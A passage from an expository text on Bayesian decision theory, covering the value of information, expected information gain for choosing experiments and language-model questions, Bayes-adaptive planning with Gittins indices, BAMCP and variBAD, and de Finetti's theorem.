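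The theorem concerns what the agent expects, given its own probabilities. The 80 per cent test is still wrong one time in five. With probability 0.08 the farmer leaves a good field empty, and with probability 0.12 plants a bad one and loses 80. If the laboratory has exaggerated the test's accuracy and the results are no better than a coin toss, a farmer who follows them will lose 4 on average compared with leaving the field empty.

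Skyrms adds that the theorem assumes the experiment is free and does not affect the facts that decide the payoff or the acts available afterwards. In his example from an Abbott and Costello film, Costello lights a match to make sure it is dry, so it can't be used later. The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" if stated without its presuppositions.

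People are often unsure what they will do with a result. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the farmer will plant even after a negative test, out of stubbornness. Doing so would cost 54.3 each time, which reduces the value of the test from 22.4 to 13.3. *Heresy in Decision Analysis*, an article from 1978, argues that preposterior modelling often fails and has damaged much of the practice of decision analysis. It recommends simpler models that treat the decision-maker's later acts as uncertain events, as the farmer's planting is treated here. Good's theorem no longer applies in this case, and if the chance of planting after a negative test were above about 74 per cent, the farmer would do better not to see the result.

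Good also assumed that the agent learns the result for certain. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the proof to observations that only make a proposition more probable, such as a glimpse of a cloth by candlelight.

The assumption of ordinary expected utility is harder to relax. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories for such agents. The ambiguity-averse agent had the same problem with Ellsberg's urn, when it was willing to pay not to hear whether the ball was yellow.

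The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act by the expected utility conditional on performing it, so an act counts as good if it is evidence of a good outcome. Skyrms shows this with a variation on Newcomb's problem. An experimenter has put a million dollars in an opaque box only if a psychological test predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The agent may also take a transparent box holding a thousand dollars. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. If the experimenter offers a free look inside the opaque box first, the agent refuses, because it knows that after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and that this would be evidence that the opaque box is empty.

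### Measuring what an experiment teaches

Preposterior analysis requires a list of acts and a utility for each outcome. A scientist or a search engine may have neither, because the eventual use of the information is still unknown. For such cases, Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 choosing the experiment with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the hypotheses.

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. It is the expected log loss of an agent that announces its own probabilities, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain from observing Y is

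H(θ) − E[H(θ|Y)] = H(Y) − E[H(Y|θ)]

The left side is the current entropy of the hypotheses minus their average entropy after the observation. The right side is the entropy of the one-step predictive minus the average entropy the outcome would have if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. Both sides equal H(θ) + H(Y) − H(θ, Y), where H(θ, Y) is the joint entropy of the hypothesis and the outcome. This quantity is called the mutual information between θ and Y.

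An agent that stores only the one-step predictive can calculate H(Y) but not E[H(Y|θ)]. The two coins show how much this matters:

| Coin | Entropy of the next toss, H(Y) | Average entropy if θ were known, E[H(Y\|θ)] | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Trick | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Suppose an agent tries to learn by always tossing the coin whose next result is harder to predict. At first, the two coins are equally unpredictable. Once the agent has tossed the trick coin, it can predict that coin perfectly, so it tosses the fair coin from then on and learns nothing more. If it instead starts out thinking the trick coin is 60 per cent likely to be two-headed, the entropy of that coin's next toss is 0.97 bits, compared with 1 bit for the fair coin, so the agent tosses only the fair coin and learns nothing at all. In general, an agent that seeks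 unpredictable outcomes will choose noise over information whenever the noise is greater than its own ignorance. An agent that maximises information gain tosses the trick coin once and then stops, because further tosses of either coin would give it no information.

Machine-learning researchers use the same quantity to choose training data. A program that learns to classify images may have millions of unlabelled examples and a budget for only a few hundred labels. Each hypothesis is a setting of all the program's parameters, and the entropy of a distribution over those settings is usually impractical to calculate. But a label has only a few possible values, so the rearranged form H(Y) − E[H(Y|θ)] is much easier to compute. *The Advantage of Cross Entropy over Entropy in Iterative Information Gathering* (Kulick, Lieck and Toussaint, 2015) credits BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement),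 an algorithm that Houlsby and colleagues published in 2011, with reviving interest in Lindley's criterion. BALD uses the rearranged form to pick examples for which the hypotheses give confident but conflicting labels. If an image is so blurred that every hypothesis gives all the labels equal probability, the predictive entropy is high but the gain is zero.

Kulick and colleagues also warn that choosing one query at a time by information gain can leave an agent temporarily stuck. In one experiment, an agent had to decide which of two models had generated a curve, and by chance the first two observations gave the wrong model a probability of about 0.9. An agent minimising expected entropy then queried a point close to those it already had, because evidence for the other model would first have moved its belief towards 0.5, where entropy is highest. They prefer to maximise the expected cross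 entropy between the old belief and the new one, which favours large changes in either direction, and an agent using this method recovered faster. However, an agent that trusts its probability of 0.9 has no reason to think it mistaken, so the argument applies mainly to agents that look only one query ahead or doubt their own priors.

### Choosing a language model's questions

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses information gain to choose the questions that a language model asks. A language model is a program trained to predict text, such as the ones behind chatbots. The main test is 20 Questions, in which the model tries to identify an animal, a celebrity or a thing by asking yes-or-no questions. A separate copy of the model, or a different model, knows the target and answers.

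On each turn, the questioner generates a varied list of possible targets, discards those that don't fit the earlier answers, and gives the rest equal probability. It then proposes several questions. For each question, it uses the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" under each remaining target to calculate H(Y) and E[H(Y|θ)]. It asks the question with the largest H(Y) − E[H(Y|θ)].

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the calculation with invented numbers for a game in which the target is a man born in the 20th century:

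| Question | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy if the person were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Prefers thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The question about metal is like the fair coin because its answer is hard to predict and would be nearly as hard to predict if the questioner knew that the target was Barack Obama. A rule based on the entropy of the answer ranks it a close second to "European?" and well above "An artist?", although the artist question is expected to yield 15 times as much information. Earlier methods for choosing a language model's questions generally assumed that the target fixes the answer. Under that assumption E[H(Y|θ)] is zero, so these methods were in effect maximising predictive entropy. Leaving out the second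 term doesn't save computation, because both terms use the same answer probabilities.

Choudhury and colleagues tested six language models on 100 targets of each kind. They also ran versions of the method with one part changed. These are the percentages of games won, averaged over the six models:

| Targets | Model simply asks | Highest predictive entropy | Highest information gain | Information gain without discarding misfits |
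|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 36 | 76 | 86 | 33 |
| Celebrities | 28 | 55 | 74 | 29 |
| Things | 27 | 42 | 52 | 18 |

Information gain beat predictive entropy in all 18 combinations of model and target type, by 13 percentage points on average. Some of the gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance in 100 games, but it is very unlikely that all 18 would favour the same rule by chance. The advantage was largest for celebrities. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably win more games without help, but this matters less for the comparison because both rules were tested on the same models.

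The last column shows that a calculation of information gain is only as good as the hypotheses that go into it. In this version, the program still maximised information gain, but it took its hypotheses straight from the model, with the earlier questions and answers in the prompt. It did worse on average than a model that chose its questions without any such calculation. Choudhury and colleagues found that the models often suggested targets that contradicted earlier answers and became too confident too early. Rainforth, one of the team, gives an example in the talk *Intelligent Information Gathering with LLMs and Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026). After learning only that the target was known for contributions to the arts and not to science, a model made 200 independent guesses. Only six different names appeared, and 93 of the guesses were Vincent van Gogh.

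In a second experiment, the questioner asked five multiple-choice questions to learn a user's taste in films, then recommended ten films. A language model played each of 200 users and rated the recommendations from 1 to 5. Choosing questions by information gain led to better ratings than letting the questioner ask freely, though the improvement was smaller than in the guessing game. Choosing by predictive entropy brought no improvement. Predictive entropy is high whenever an answer is hard to predict, as with a person's favourite ice cream, even if the answer reveals nothing about their taste in films. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how much real users would benefit.

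### When a bit is worth nothing

Expected information gain equals the value of information when the agent's decision is to report probabilities for the hypotheses and its report is scored by log loss. The agent's expected loss is H(θ) if it reports now and E[H(θ|Y)] if it observes Y first. The difference is the value of observing Y, and it is also the expected information gain. For any other decision, the value of an observation can differ from this gain.

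The soil test yields 0.27 bits of information about drainage and is worth 22.4 to the farmer. Suppose the farmer switches to a cheaper crop that loses only 10 if it fails. Planting it without a test has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 10 = 34. A negative test lowers the chance of success to 0.143, but planting is still worth 5.7 on average. The test still yields 0.27 bits, but it is worth nothing because the farmer plants whatever the result. If the harvest depends only on the weather, even a perfect soil test is worth nothing, although it would yield 0.97 bits about drainage.

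The measures can also rank questions in opposite orders. Suppose a phone has one of four equally likely faults. A new battery fixes faults A, B and C, while fault D needs a software reset. The right repair is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. With no further information, the technician should replace the battery, which works with probability 0.75.

| Question | Information gain | Value for the choice of repair |
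|---|---|---|
| Is it D? | 0.81 bits | 0.25 |
| Is it A or B? | 1 bit | 0 |
| Is it A or C? | 1 bit | 0 |

Asking whether the fault is D settles which repair to make. Asking whether it is A or B gives more information, but some of that information only distinguishes between faults that need the same repair. If the fault is neither A nor B, it is equally likely to be C or D, and replacing the battery is still as good as any other repair.

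Chen, Renders and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Online Learning for Optimizing Value of Information*, study this kind of problem for a virtual agent that diagnoses customers' phones. The agent should learn just enough to choose the right solution, at the lowest total cost of questions. The method they build on draws a line between every two hypotheses that call for different solutions. A test removes a line when its result rules out the hypothesis at either end. Each line is weighted by the product of its two hypotheses' probabilities, and the agent picks the test expected to remove the most weight. In the phone example, the lines run from D to each of A, B and C. Asking about D removes all of them, whereas either of the other questions removes five sixths on average. The method therefore ranks the questions by how useful they are for the decision, but still gives the weaker ones high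 scores. On data from a real troubleshooting service, Chen and colleagues report costs 16 per cent lower on average than with common heuristics.

Two questions that are worthless separately can still be valuable together. If the technician can't ask directly about D, the answers to "Is it A or B?" and "Is it A or C?" jointly identify the fault and raise the chance of a correct repair from 0.75 to 1. A technician who values one question at a time would ask neither and leave a quarter of the phones broken, whereas one who maximises information gain would ask both. Information gain is therefore a useful guide when the agent can't calculate the value of a whole series of questions. Some methods for repeated choices, such as information-directed sampling, weigh it against the reward the agent gives up to get it. To value the series exactly, the technician must work backwards from the last question,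 as the gambler did with the green box. Chen and colleagues note that finding the best series is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

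## Bayes-adaptive decision processes: planning over beliefs

The gambler with the green box valued the first coin by working backwards from the last one, and the phone technician needed to do the same with a series of questions. Their problems were simple in that the options stayed the same while the agent learned about them. A robot that explores a corridor learns where it leads, but it also ends up at the far end. Bayes-adaptive decision processes account for changes in both the agent's knowledge and its situation in a single calculation.

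### Adding the belief to the state

A Markov decision process describes a sequential problem in which the agent knows how the world works. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r for each step. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the agent can forget how it got there. The agent usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward the agent expects from there if it acts as well as possible. It satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

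V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) [r + γV(s′)]

The Chain problem, a common test for learning methods, has five states in a row. One action moves the agent one state forward with probability 0.8 and sends it back to the start with probability 0.2. The other action reverses these probabilities. Returning to the start gives a reward of 2, and moving forward gives 10 in the last state and nothing elsewhere. An agent that knows these probabilities and rewards should always choose the first action.

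If the agent doesn't know the probabilities, its position in the chain no longer determines what it should do, because the best action also depends on what it has seen the two actions do so far. The solution is to treat the agent's posterior, b, as part of the state. Bellman studied problems of this kind in the 1950s. In control engineering, Feldbaum's dual control theory of 1960 concerned signals that both steer a machine and test how it responds, and *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, traces the field's early work to that literature. Martin's 1967 book *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* and Duff's 2002 doctoral thesis developed the version that researchers now call the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Its Bellman equation is

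V(s,b) = max_a Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a,b) [r + γV(s′,b′)]

Here b is the belief state and b′ is what it becomes after the agent sees action a lead from s to s′. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, writes the transition from (s,b) to (s′,b′) as a product of two factors. The first is the one-step predictive, p(s′|s,a,b), which supplies the weights in the sum. The second is Bayes' rule, which turns b and the observed transition into b′. An agent that keeps only the one-step predictive has the weights but can't compute b′, so it can't evaluate V(s′,b′).

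In the survey's standard representation of b, the agent keeps a count for every possible next state, for each state and action. These counts extend the two that recorded a coin's heads and tails, and the agent forecasts and updates with them in the same way.

An agent that maximises V(s,b) is Bayes-optimal. It receives no separate reward for learning, and it explores only when it expects the information to raise its later rewards by more than the reward it gives up by exploring. It usually collects less reward at first than an agent that already knew the true hypothesis, as *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, because it has to use some of its early steps to find out which hypothesis is true.

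### Two rounds with an unknown arm

The simplest case is a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options, or arms, and the physical state never changes. Suppose there are two rounds and no discounting. The agent knows that a safe arm gives an average reward of 0.55. An unknown arm gives a reward of 1 with fixed probability θ and 0 otherwise, and the agent's forecast for it is 0.5. The agent's belief about θ is a beta distribution, whose two parameters act as counts of successes and failures.

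With one round left, the agent should choose whichever arm has the higher forecast. With two rounds left, it works out the forecasts it might hold after the first:

| Belief about the unknown arm | Forecast after a success | Forecast after a failure | Total from trying it first | Total from the safe arm twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.108 | 1.10 |
| Beta(2,2) | 0.600 | 0.400 | 1.075 | 1.10 |
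| Beta(100,100) | 0.502 | 0.498 | 1.05 | 1.10 |

With a Beta(1,1) prior, the agent that tries the unknown arm expects a reward of 0.5 in the first round. Half the time it succeeds and plays the arm again for an expected 0.667, and half the time it fails and switches to the safe arm for 0.55. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108. Trying the arm gives up 0.05 in the first round, slightly less than the value of information, which is 0.5 × (0.667 − 0.55) = 0.058.

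With Beta(100,100), the agent would return to the safe arm whatever happened, because it would take 23 successes in a row to lift its forecast above 0.55. The information is therefore worth nothing, and the agent loses 0.05 by trying the arm. With Beta(2,2), the information is worth 0.025, which is still less than the 0.05 loss. If there were three rounds, the agent could use the same information twice and could keep learning. Trying the Beta(2,2) arm first would then be worth 1.66, against 1.65 for choosing the safe arm every round.

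### Planning with the average as if it were fixed

One shortcut is to average the hypotheses into a single model and plan many steps ahead in it. *EUBRL* (2025) calls this model the "mean MDP" and describes it as a simple yet effective alternative to full Bayesian planning, which usually requires too much computation. Planning in the mean MDP keeps b fixed, so the second term of the Bellman equation becomes V(s′,b) instead of V(s′,b′).

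In the two-round problem, this planner forecasts 0.5 for the unknown arm in both rounds, whatever happens in the first. It values trying the arm at 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05 for all three beliefs in the table. That value is correct only for Beta(100,100), and with Beta(1,1) the error leads to the wrong choice. Planning over more rounds doesn't help, because each extra round just adds another comparison of 0.5 with 0.55.

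Updating the belief after each real step and planning again doesn't help either, because the agent never plays the unknown arm and so never gets any data about it. With a uniform belief about θ, an agent that eventually learned which arm was better would average about 0.65 per round in the long run, while this one would stay at 0.55. The shortcut does less harm when the agent learns about every option regardless of what it chooses, as when an investor follows the price of a share without buying it.

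The averaged model can also make an agent too persistent. Suppose a robot thinks a door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked. In the averaged model, each push opens the door with probability one half, independently of earlier pushes, so a plan to push five times appears to have a 97 per cent chance of success. The true chance is 50 per cent, because if the first push fails, the others will too. The mistake is keeping the average fixed during planning. If the planner recalculated it after every imagined step, using the whole imagined history, it would get the right answer for both the arm and the door.

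Some methods keep the averaged model but add a reward bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. The bonus gets the agent to sample the unknown arm, but someone has to choose its size. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, observe that early behaviour is very sensitive to that choice and that detailed prior knowledge is hard to express as a bonus.

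### The Gittins index

For one family of multi-armed bandit problems, John Gittins and David Jones published an exact solution in 1974 that avoids planning over all the arms together. Peter Whittle recalled a colleague who, when asked how he would respond to news of a solution, said that it was not the sort of problem that could be solved.

Their solution gives each arm a number, now called its Gittins index, and the agent always plays the arm with the highest one. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain the index as a comparison with a sure alternative. Imagine that the agent can choose only between the unknown arm and a safe arm that pays λ every round. If λ is low, the agent should try the unknown arm, and if λ is high, it shouldn't bother. The index is the λ at which it is indifferent. It can also be written as

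G(b) = max_τ E[discounted reward before stopping] / E[discounted number of rounds before stopping]

where τ is a rule for when to stop playing the arm, based on the results so far. In the two-round problem with Beta(1,1), the best rule is to stop after a failure. The agent then expects 0.5 + 0.333 = 0.833 in reward over an average of 1.5 rounds, which gives an index of 0.556. The safe arm paid 0.55, so trying the unknown arm was only just worthwhile.

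*Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) tabulates the index for longer problems. The following table combines those values with the values for one and two rounds. The forecast for the next round is 0.5 in every column.

| Rounds left | Beta(1,1) | Beta(2,2) | Beta(4,4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.533 | 0.519 |
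| 40 | 0.811 | 0.724 | 0.645 |
| 80 | 0.856 | 0.769 | 0.681 |
| No fixed end, γ = 0.99 | 0.870 | 0.784 | 0.695 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent with a uniform belief should prefer the unknown arm to a safe arm that pays 0.86 every round, although its forecast for the unknown arm is only 0.5. The index can also rank two arms in the opposite order from their forecasts. With the same discount factor, an arm with counts of 2 and 3 has a forecast of 0.4 and an index of 0.673, while an arm with counts of 6 and 6 has a forecast of 0.5 and an index of 0.650. With 40 rounds left, the second arm has a very slightly higher index. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* shows that increasing the prior variance never lowers the index when rewards are normally distributed.

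The agent can calculate the index for each arm separately, which greatly reduces the computation. For a problem with three arms and 100 rounds, the formulas in Villar and colleagues give about 1.1 billion calculations for working backwards and about 4,900 for the index. The same table of index values works for any number of arms. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, provides free software for the most common kinds of reward and argues that people have overestimated how hard the index is to calculate.

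Villar and colleagues also simulated clinical trials with 148 patients and two treatments, one of which cured 30 per cent of patients and the other 50 per cent. Assigning patients at random in equal numbers cured 59.2 on average. Giving each patient the treatment with the higher current forecast cured 67.8, and using the Gittins index cured 70.2. Giving everyone the better treatment from the start would have cured 74. The forecast rule, which uses only the one-step predictive, could settle early on the worse treatment, so its results varied much more between trials than those of the index.

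Using the index instead of random assignment reduced a trial's chance of detecting the difference between the treatments from 81 per cent to 36 per cent. An agent that maximises its own discounted reward stops testing an arm once further tests no longer seem worthwhile, even though it may still be quite unsure about that arm. If a trial is also meant to guide the treatment of future patients, the utility has to include them.

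Scully and Terenin call the optimality theorem "rather fragile". It requires that playing one arm leaves the others unchanged and gives no information about them. The two green boxes from the sack break this condition, because a payout from one proves that the other is empty. A fixed final round breaks it too, because the number of rounds left is part of every arm's situation and falls whichever arm the agent plays. The index is still exact for one unknown arm against one safe arm, but with several unknown arms it is an approximation, usually a good one. In a general decision process, such as the Chain problem, an action moves the agent to a new state where all the actions have different consequences, so the agent can't value each action on its own.

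Comparing each option with a sure alternative can still be useful outside bandit problems. In one of Scully and Terenin's examples, the agent has already found a prize of 10 and may pay 1 to open either of two closed boxes before keeping its best prize. The first box contains 14 with probability 1/2, the second contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. If the agent could open only one, it should open the first, for an expected net gain of 1 instead of 0.6. Because it can open both, it does better to start with the second, for an expected total of 11.4 instead of 11.3. The indices are 12 for the first box and 13 for the second, so the agent can find the right order by ranking the boxes by index, without searching through the possible plans.

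### Searching the tree of beliefs

When no index applies, the agent can evaluate the Bellman equation by building a tree. Each branch is an action followed by a possible next state, and each node has its own belief. With two actions, each of which can lead to any of five states, every step multiplies the number of branches by ten, so looking ten steps ahead means examining ten billion branches. The agent can merge branches that lead to the same state and the same counts, but the tree still grows too fast for most problems.

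A method that needs less computation, which the *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* survey credits to Dearden and colleagues, scores each action by its expected return plus the value of perfect information about it. It repeats the preposterior calculation at every step. Because it looks only one step ahead, it can undervalue an action that becomes useful after several more steps.

BAMCP (Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning), the algorithm that Guez and colleagues introduced, samples the tree instead of drawing all of it. Before each real action, it repeats the following steps until it runs out of time:

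1. Draw one complete hypothesis about the world from the current posterior.
2. Simulate a run of actions and outcomes in which that hypothesis is true. At each node, choose the action with the highest average return so far, plus an allowance for actions that earlier simulations have seldom tried.
3. When the run leaves the part of the tree already built, add a node and finish the run with a simple default policy.
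4. Update the average return of every action taken along the way.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average return at the root of the tree.

Each node ends up with the right mixture of hypotheses, even though the algorithm never applies Bayes' rule inside the tree. Suppose it simulates inserting a coin into the green box 1,000 times. About 500 simulations use the good box and 500 use the empty one. The first coin pays in about 450 simulations, all with the good box, and fails in about 550, of which 50 have the good box and 500 the empty one. The share of good boxes at the node for "one failure" is therefore 50/550, or 1/11, which is the posterior the gambler calculated earlier. Guez and colleagues prove that the mixture matches the posterior at every node.

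The proof requires the simulated agent to choose its actions from the history alone, without using the hypothesis drawn in step 1. If it could use the hypothesis, it would insert coins only when the box was good, and it would value the game at 40 dollars instead of the correct 38.61.

According to *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014), BAMCP needs about K draws from the posterior and one belief update to run K simulations of T steps each, whereas updating inside the tree requires about TK draws and many updates. BAMCP saves the most time when each update is slow, as it is for hypotheses with many interacting parts. It can also draw only the parts of a hypothesis that a simulation reaches, which made it 35 times faster in one maze.

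Guez and colleagues compared BAMCP with several other methods on standard test problems. These are some of the average total rewards:

| Task | BAMCP | Averaged model with a bonus | Sampled models combined optimistically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double loop, 9 states | 387.6 | 386.0 | 371.5 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 72.9 | 67.5 | 59.3 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 32.7 | 10.0 | 21.8 |
| Maze with flags, 264 states | 965.2 | 184.6 | 671.3 |

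The averaged model with a bonus did nearly as well as BAMCP on the smallest problem but far worse on the two largest. The comparison somewhat favored the other methods, because Guez and colleagues tuned those methods' settings for each task but kept BAMCP's exploration setting fixed.

With unlimited simulations, BAMCP converges to the Bayes-optimal choice, but with no guarantee of how long this takes. Guez and colleagues checked it against Gittins indices on a choice between a safe arm with a reward of 0.5 and an unknown arm, using a discount factor of 0.95. When the unknown arm has counts of 17 and 19, its forecast is 0.472 but its index is 0.5044, so trying it is correct. The two choices differ in total value by only about 0.004 out of 10, so BAMCP took many simulations to tell them apart. A planner can make a larger error if the best plan lies in a part of the tree where most plans do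 badly, because the search may avoid that part for a long time.

BAMCP also depends on a good prior. Guez and colleagues tested it on an infinite grid where each cell's chance of holding a reward was the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. BAMCP earned more with the correct prior than with the row and column priors swapped. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that BAMCP's successes have been in problems with discrete states and actions, which leaves out most problems in robotics.

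### Learning a policy that acts on beliefs

Another approach does most of the computation during training, so that the agent needs no tree search in a new task. It uses meta-learning, in which a neural network is trained on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) trains an agent with three parts this way. An encoder takes everything the agent has observed in the current task and outputs the means and variances of a few numbers that describe the task. These means and variances serve as an approximate belief state. A decoder uses the description to predict rewards and transitions, including ones the agent has not yet observed, so the encoder must learn what past observations imply about the rest of the task. The policy takes the physical state and the approximate belief as inputs and learns to maximise reward over the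 whole period of adaptation.

The first test was a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells systematically until it finds the goal, and from the second episode it does as well as an agent that knew where the goal was. VariBAD matched the Bayes-optimal agent from the third episode. Posterior sampling, which needs less computation and acts on one sampled hypothesis at a time, took six episodes to match it. The decoder's predictions showed that variBAD had ruled out the cells it had visited, and the variances in its belief fell almost to zero once it found the goal.

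Zintgraf and colleagues then tested simulated robots that had to discover which direction or speed of running earned a reward, or to walk with unfamiliar physical properties. Of the five methods they compared, only variBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, although the other three were not designed to. RL², a simpler method, trains a network with memory on reward alone, without a decoder or an explicit belief. It did worse than variBAD on one of the four tasks, and it learned more slowly and less steadily. Its success on the other tasks suggests that a network can learn to use its history in place of an explicit belief.

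VariBAD has none of BAMCP's formal guarantees, and it needs training tasks similar to those it will face. Zintgraf and colleagues expect that on unfamiliar tasks the encoder will update the belief wrongly and the policy will receive beliefs it never learned to interpret. They suggest further training or explicit planning to address this.

More recent work has added planning to the learned belief. *VariBASeD* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 extension of variBAD planned ahead but did not update the posterior during planning, the same simplification as in the averaged model. Its own method simulates many possible futures in parallel and updates a separate belief in each. It gives more weight to futures with higher rewards, then trains the policy to imitate the actions that led to them.

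De Vries and colleagues varied the amount of planning and repeated each experiment 30 times. In a gridworld with uncertain rewards, increasing the search from 8 futures of one step to 32 futures of four steps clearly improved performance. When the task was to find the maximum of an unknown function, going from 8 to 32 futures made performance slightly worse. They suggest that the noise from a smaller search had been helping the agent to explore. In both tasks, performance soon levelled off and then declined a little as training continued. The comparison method, RL², failed to learn, possibly because they had not tuned it well. The experiments therefore don't show whether planning over a learned belief is better than training on reward alone, and the evidence that more planning helps comes from one small gridworld.

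## Joint predictions: what can stand in for the posterior

The planners in the previous section all carry a belief about hypotheses, exact or approximate, because they need to know how their forecasts would change after each observation. An agent can store the same information in another form. Suppose a player has forgotten what is inside the gambling boxes but remembers the probability of each pair of results from the first two coins:

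| First coin | Second coin | Green box | Brown box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | Pays | 0.405 | 0.2025 |
| Pays | Fails | 0.045 | 0.2475 |
| Fails | Pays | 0.045 | 0.2475 |
| Fails | Fails | 0.505 | 0.3025 |

After a payout from the green box, the forecast for the second coin is 0.405 / (0.405 + 0.045) = 0.9. After a failure, it is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.505) = 0.082. A player who updated a belief about the two green boxes would get the same forecasts, so the player who remembers only the table can plan the two-coin game just as well. Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022), in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning*, use the general rule, which is the definition of conditional probability:

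p(y_n+1 | y_1, …, y_n) = p(y_1, …, y_n, y_n+1) / p(y_1, …, y_n)

Both terms on the right come from the joint predictive. Kirsch and colleagues propose using the rule to update a neural network's forecasts with new data without retraining it.

### What the joint predictive is enough for

The joint predictive is enough for any decision whose payoff depends only on the agent's actions and the outcomes it covers, provided it gives the probabilities of those outcomes for every sequence of actions the agent might take. The proof extends the one for a single bet. Let a plan π specify an action after every possible history. Write y for a whole sequence of outcomes y_1, …, y_n, and a for the actions the plan takes when that sequence occurs. Then

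EU(π) = Σ_θ p(θ|D) Σ_y p(y|a,θ) u(a,y)

= Σ_y p(y|a,D) u(a,y)

The second line only changes the order of the sums, and the single-bet result is the case n = 1. The hypotheses drop out because the agent has averaged the probabilities of whole sequences, not of separate steps.

The joint predictive has to cover every observation the agent might use, so a farmer who may buy the satellite photograph needs one that includes it. It also has to predict the results of the agent's own actions. Suppose people who take a supplement recover faster than people who don't. This could be because the supplement works or because healthier people are more likely to take it. The two hypotheses can give the same joint probabilities for any number of patients a doctor only observes, but they give different probabilities for patients if the doctor tosses a coin to decide who takes the supplement. A joint predictive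 that covers only observed patients therefore doesn't help the doctor decide whether to run a randomized trial.

An agent never needs to distinguish hypotheses that assign the same probabilities to observations under every possible sequence of actions. For example, the 45 open holes in the brown box's wheel might be side by side or spread evenly around it. If the wheel stops at a random hole, no series of coins can provide evidence for one arrangement over the other. A player who merges both into θ = 0.45 makes the same forecasts, and values each plan the same, as a player who keeps them separate. The arrangement would matter only if the player could look inside, or if someone offered a prize for guessing it correctly.

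### De Finetti's theorem

Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s that an agent's joint forecasts can determine its beliefs about hypotheses. His theorem applies to exchangeable sequences, in which the probability of a series of outcomes doesn't depend on their order. Tosses of one coin are exchangeable if the agent gives heads-heads-tails the same probability as tails-heads-heads, and likewise for any other reordering. Daily temperatures are not exchangeable, because a warm day is more likely after a warm day than after a cold one.

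The theorem, which Mittal and colleagues use to justify training on sequences, states that if an infinite sequence is exchangeable, there are a parameter θ and exactly one distribution μ over it such that, for every n,

p(y_1, …, y_n) = ∫ p(y_1|θ) × … × p(y_n|θ) dμ(θ)

The agent forecasts as if θ were drawn from μ and each outcome were then generated independently given θ. For binary outcomes, θ is the long-run share of successes and μ is the agent's belief about that share.

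The gambling boxes show how the forecasts determine μ. The probability that the first n coins all pay is the average of θ^n:

| Box | One coin pays | First two pay | First three pay | First four pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 0.45 | 0.203 | 0.091 | 0.041 |
| Green | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.365 | 0.328 |
| Blue | 0.45 | 0.270 | 0.182 | 0.131 |

These averages are the moments of the distribution of θ. Because θ lies between 0 and 1, the infinite list of moments determines that distribution. An agent with the full joint predictive therefore has enough information to work out its posterior, even if it has never considered a hypothesis.

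A shorter joint predictive leaves some of the posterior undetermined. A fourth box could have a θ that is equally likely to be about 0.19 or about 0.71. Its first three moments match those of the blue box, so the two boxes give the same probability to every sequence of up to three results. But the probability of four payouts in a row is 0.128 for the new box and 0.131 for the blue one. A player with three coins can treat the boxes as identical, even though one has two possible values of θ and the other has a continuous range, but a player with 100 coins can't. The joint predictive needs to extend only as far as the outcomes that affect the payoff or the agent's later choices.

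The theorem does not hold for every finite sequence. Suppose someone draws both balls from an urn that holds one black ball and one white. The order makes no difference to the probabilities, but the second ball always differs from the first. No mixture of independent draws can produce this, because in such a mixture a black ball never makes the next ball less likely to be black. The theorem also doesn't cover outcomes that depend on the agent's position, as in the Chain problem, because they aren't exchangeable. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved a related theorem for Markov chains in 1980. The formula for EU(π) doesn't depend on the assumptions of either theorem, because it holds for any hypotheses that assign probabilities to the outcomes.

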